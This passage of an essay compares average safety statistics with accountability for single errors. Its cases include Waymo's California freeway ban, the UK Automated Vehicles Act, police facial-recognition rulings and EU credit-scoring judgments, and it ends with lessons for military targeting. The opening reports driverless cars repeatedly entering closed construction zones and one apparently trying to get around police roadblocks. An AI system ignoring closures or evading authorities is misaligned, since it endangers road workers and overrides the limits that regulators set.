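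A driver has to obey every road closure, no matter how few crashes they have had. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

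In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars over a software fault that could make them drive into closed construction zones. The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

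Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The incident therefore adds nothing to the company's crash rate, just as the gunner's unchecked shot adds nothing to the rate of civilian injuries if it happens to injure no civilians.

Even if such incidents did cause injuries, the average might hardly change. Waymo's 82% reduction means that its cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a closed construction zone, and that on those miles the cars injure people at 100 times the average human rate. The overall figure becomes

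0.9999 × 18% + 0.0001 × 10,000% ≈ 19%

Waymo could still report 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although its cars would be extremely dangerous to road workers.

Three cars making the same mistake at one closure also suggests a shared cause. If each car had an independent 1% chance of ignoring the closure, the chance that three given cars would all ignore it would be one in a million. A few incidents can therefore reveal a fault that did not show up in millions of miles of driving.

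The restriction may cause some additional crashes. If Waymo's advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as it is overall, passengers who now travel on freeways with a human driver face more than five times the risk of an injury crash per mile. But the 82% figure doesn't include a separate rate for freeways, and the people at risk in a construction zone are workers who gain nothing from the ride. Waymo had already had one chance to correct the fault. These are good reasons to restrict the cars until the company has fixed it, even if the restriction does cause some additional crashes.

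The DMV let Waymo's cars keep using city streets, so it did not reject the average altogether, but it narrowed the permit to exclude the conditions in which they had repeatedly failed. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. Single violations can also have consequences. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes new state rules that let the authorities cite a driverless car for breaking traffic law.

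### Authorising a vehicle and penalising a mistake

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* combines a general safety standard with responsibility for particular mistakes. Before authorising a vehicle, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. "Legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so Parliament expected that authorised vehicles would sometimes break the rules. The assessment must refer to particular locations and circumstances, which the authorisation must specify. A good record on motorways therefore does not entitle a company to use its vehicles in town centres.

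Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for it, called the authorised self-driving entity. If the vehicle commits even one infraction, the transport secretary may fine the company, order it to prevent similar infractions, or order it to compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. One infraction is also enough to justify suspending or withdrawing the authorisation.

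Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 journeys and commits an infraction on ten of them (0.01%), which the transport secretary considers an acceptably low risk. The fleet can keep its authorisation, but the company may have to pay a penalty for each infraction, and it cannot avoid one by proving that the other 99,990 journeys were lawful.

The transport secretary can use these powers even if the company took proper care. The secretary need only be satisfied that the vehicle committed the infraction, unless a separately licensed operator wholly caused it. In this respect the Act treats obeying traffic law more like a duty of result than a duty of conduct. This avoids having to decide whether a machine was careful, and gives the company a reason to prevent infractions even when its vehicles' average performance is acceptable.

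The Act also requires the transport secretary to publish a yearly report on the general performance of automated vehicles and, separately, to have arrangements for identifying particular incidents, finding their causes and deciding on penalties. If the government monitored only general performance, it could miss a dangerous fault at roadworks. It also could not tell from individual incidents alone whether roads were becoming safer overall.

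Parliament required the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average, which includes people who are drunk or distracted. Suppose careful drivers cover 80% of all miles and have one crash per million miles, while careless drivers cover the rest and have six. The average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 crashes per million miles

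A fleet with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be 25% below the average but still less safe than a careful driver. Similarly, a weapon can make fewer mistakes than careless crews and still fall short of the reasonable commander standard.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, considers a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but does not adopt one. The department expects British trials in the near future to be too small to show that such a target had been met. If careful drivers seriously injured someone once in every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Crash figures also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a new vehicle.

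The draft instead lists behaviours that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards, obeying temporary restrictions at roadworks and responding to the emergency services. It also says that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. That would prevent a company from offsetting greater danger to cyclists with greater safety for its passengers. The department thinks that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will, as a group, be as safe as them. This seems plausible, but only the yearly monitoring can confirm it, because a vehicle might pass every test and still fail in situations the examiners did not think of.

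### One face among half a million

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a police watchlist. South Wales Police used it about 50 times in 2017 and 2018 and scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on two of those occasions. He was not on the watchlist, the software would have deleted his data almost immediately, and no officer spoke to him.

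Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with private life must have a proper legal basis and be proportionate. Proportionate here means striking a fair balance between a person's rights and the community's interests, which is different from the proportionality rule for attacks in war. Bridges' lawyer argued that the court should count the effect on everyone whose face the police had scanned. The police scanned an average of about 10,000 faces per deployment, so even a small effect on each person might add up to a large one.

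The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in its full judgment in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). The judges considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that the number of other people who had experienced the same effect did not give it more weight. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote, because the balancing exercise is not mathematical and "calls for judgement".

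Two features of the case limit how far this passage applies. The judges did not strictly need to decide on proportionality, because they had already ruled that the deployments lacked a proper legal basis, as officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. They also accepted that a court might consider the effect on everyone when someone challenges a general policy, but Bridges had complained about two specific occasions.

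The passage is also open to criticism because the court weighed the benefits of scanning the whole crowd, such as two arrests on the first occasion, against the effect on one man. If courts always compared the total benefit with the effect on one person, almost any mass surveillance with a small effect on each person would seem proportionate.

Still, the court's reasoning does little to help excuse a serious error by pointing to a low average. If an effect on one person does not weigh more because others are also affected, it should not weigh less because many people were unaffected. A wrongful arrest would be just as serious for the person arrested if the police had scanned 500,000 other people without incident. In war, however, a commander must add up the expected deaths of all the civilians around a target, so the remark about multiplication cannot apply to proportionality in attack.

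### Why the police needed statistics about bias

Bridges won on another ground that required more statistical evidence from the police. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The Court of Appeal described this as a continuing duty of process that an authority cannot delegate. South Wales Police breached it by never properly checking whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but said the purpose of the duty was to make the police find out whether it was.

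A police officer examined 290 alerts and concluded that there was no bias. Of these, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the people wrongly matched were white. The court held that the review was not enough, because the officer did not know who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

That missing information could change the conclusion completely. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people, the officer's percentages would imply about 205 false alerts for white people and three for everyone else.

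| People scanned who were not white | Their false alert rate | False alert rate for white people |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 300 | 1.00% | 0.21% |

The same alerts are consistent with software that makes far fewer mistakes with minorities than with other people, about as many, or almost five times as many. The police could not recover the missing numbers because they deleted unmatched faces to protect people's privacy. The court accepted this, but held that the police still had to test the software another way.

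The police also relied on a human check. Nobody would be stopped unless two people, including at least one officer, had decided to act on the match. The court found this insufficient, partly because people are known to make mistakes when identifying strangers. The police could not rely on the manufacturer's assurances either, because it kept the details of its training data secret.

Here the law required aggregate evidence. Nobody can tell from one mistaken stop whether software treats groups differently, however carefully an officer reviews the match. Error rates can therefore still be necessary when there is a duty to assess each case, and for some duties they are the only suitable evidence.

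### A brother on the watchlist

In February 2024, facial recognition software used by London's Metropolitan Police matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo later challenged the force's policy, but the High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal was planned.

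The police commissioner said that the cameras had scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and triggered 12 false alerts, according to The Record. That impressive rate, about one false alert per 250,000 faces, is an average over everyone who walked past, most of whom looked nothing like anyone on a watchlist. The risk is much higher for a wanted man's brother. Lavender reportedly had a similar weakness with brothers who passed on their phones.

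The rate also leaves out wanted people whom the software missed. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the police routinely delete watchlists after each operation, so no one can independently check these misses. They add that the police rely on a 2023 laboratory evaluation to meet their equality duty. Such an evaluation can measure error rates for different groups, but the results may not hold on a crowded street at dusk.

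The High Court's decision in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026) depended on whether the policy restrained officers' discretion, not on how accurate the software was. The policy dates from September 2024, after police stopped Thompson, and the court did not examine the earlier one. The 2024 policy allows deployments only for listed purposes, at permitted locations and with a watchlist that follows set rules. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate in all the circumstances. Trained officers assess every alert before anyone acts on it.

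The police therefore make one assessment for the deployment and another for each match. People can make a similar assessment before activating an autonomous weapon, but nobody assesses the individual match before the weapon strikes. The London policy would be much harder to defend if matches led to arrests without anyone assessing them first.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

A credit score is openly based on statistics about a group. An agency uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Lenders care about their total losses over thousands of loans, so an accurate average is useful to them, but an applicant who is refused wants to know why.

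Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. When it allows such a decision for a contract or with the person's consent, the company must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

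In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to banks. On that view, an applicant could be refused a loan and get a proper explanation from neither company, since the bank could say that it did not calculate the score and the agency that it did not refuse the loan.

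In February 2025, the same court decided what an adequate explanation contains (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be.

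Suppose a credit agency proves that its scores wrongly reject at most 1% of reliable applicants. That would help a regulator compare it with other agencies, but it would not explain why a particular woman was refused credit. If the agency tells her that she would have passed without an unpaid bill from 2022, she can check whether the bill was hers and find any mistake that the average error rate would not reveal.

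Dun & Bradstreet also wanted to protect its trade secrets. The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides whether the information can be withheld.

These rulings do not forbid lenders from judging people by group statistics. A lender can explain its decision clearly and still refuse an applicant because people with similar finances often fail to repay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal kept the right to human intervention.

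### Licences, liability and reasons

In each setting, the authorities use aggregate evidence for some questions and require something else for others.

| Setting | What aggregate evidence can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | Permission to drive in given conditions | Citations for violations, and limits after repeated incidents |
| Automated vehicles in Britain | Authorisation for named locations and circumstances | Penalties and compensation for each infraction |
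| Police facial recognition | Checking the software for bias | Whether to deploy it on a given day and act on a given match |
| Credit scores in the EU | Using a score to predict repayment | The applicant's right to an explanation and to contest the decision |

None of these authorities treated a good average as a complete answer to a complaint about one case, but not all of them required an individual assessment in advance. Nobody reviews each turn a robotaxi makes, and the British scheme relies on penalties afterwards. Relying on penalties is workable on the road because an identifiable company can pay them, most infractions cause little or no harm, and regulators can quickly take dangerous vehicles out of service.

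### What carries over to armed conflict

War usually lacks these conditions. California restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered the closure, whereas almost nine months after the Minab school strike the Pentagon had not published its findings. The army that carries out an attack often holds most of the evidence, and courts rarely review individual strikes. Compensation can help a bereaved family but cannot undo a death. If penalties and appeals after an attack are weak, the assessment beforehand has to provide more of the protection.

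Armies could still copy California's method of narrowing a permit. After a weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a radar vehicle, the army could suspend its use near roads until engineers have found the cause, without waiting for enough strikes to calculate a new rate. But an outside regulator normally can't suspend another country's weapons, so the army would have to be willing to restrict itself.

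The SCHUFA ruling also suggests a test for human control. If an officer approves almost everyone a system lists as targets, the system is in effect making the decision. The EU regulation does not govern military targeting, but the reasoning does not depend on anything specific to credit. An army could test its officers by adding known errors to the list and counting how many they reject.

Explanations are harder to carry over from credit to military targeting because opponents would exploit them. A refused borrower who learns that an unpaid bill lowered her score may pay it, which is good for everyone, but an enemy who learns which signals make a vehicle a target can build better decoys. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling offers a partial solution, since it allows a company to disclose secrets to an authority instead of the applicant. An army could likewise give the reasons for each proposed target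 to the officer, and later to an investigator, without publishing them. The officer would need them before the strike because the person under attack cannot contest the decision afterwards.
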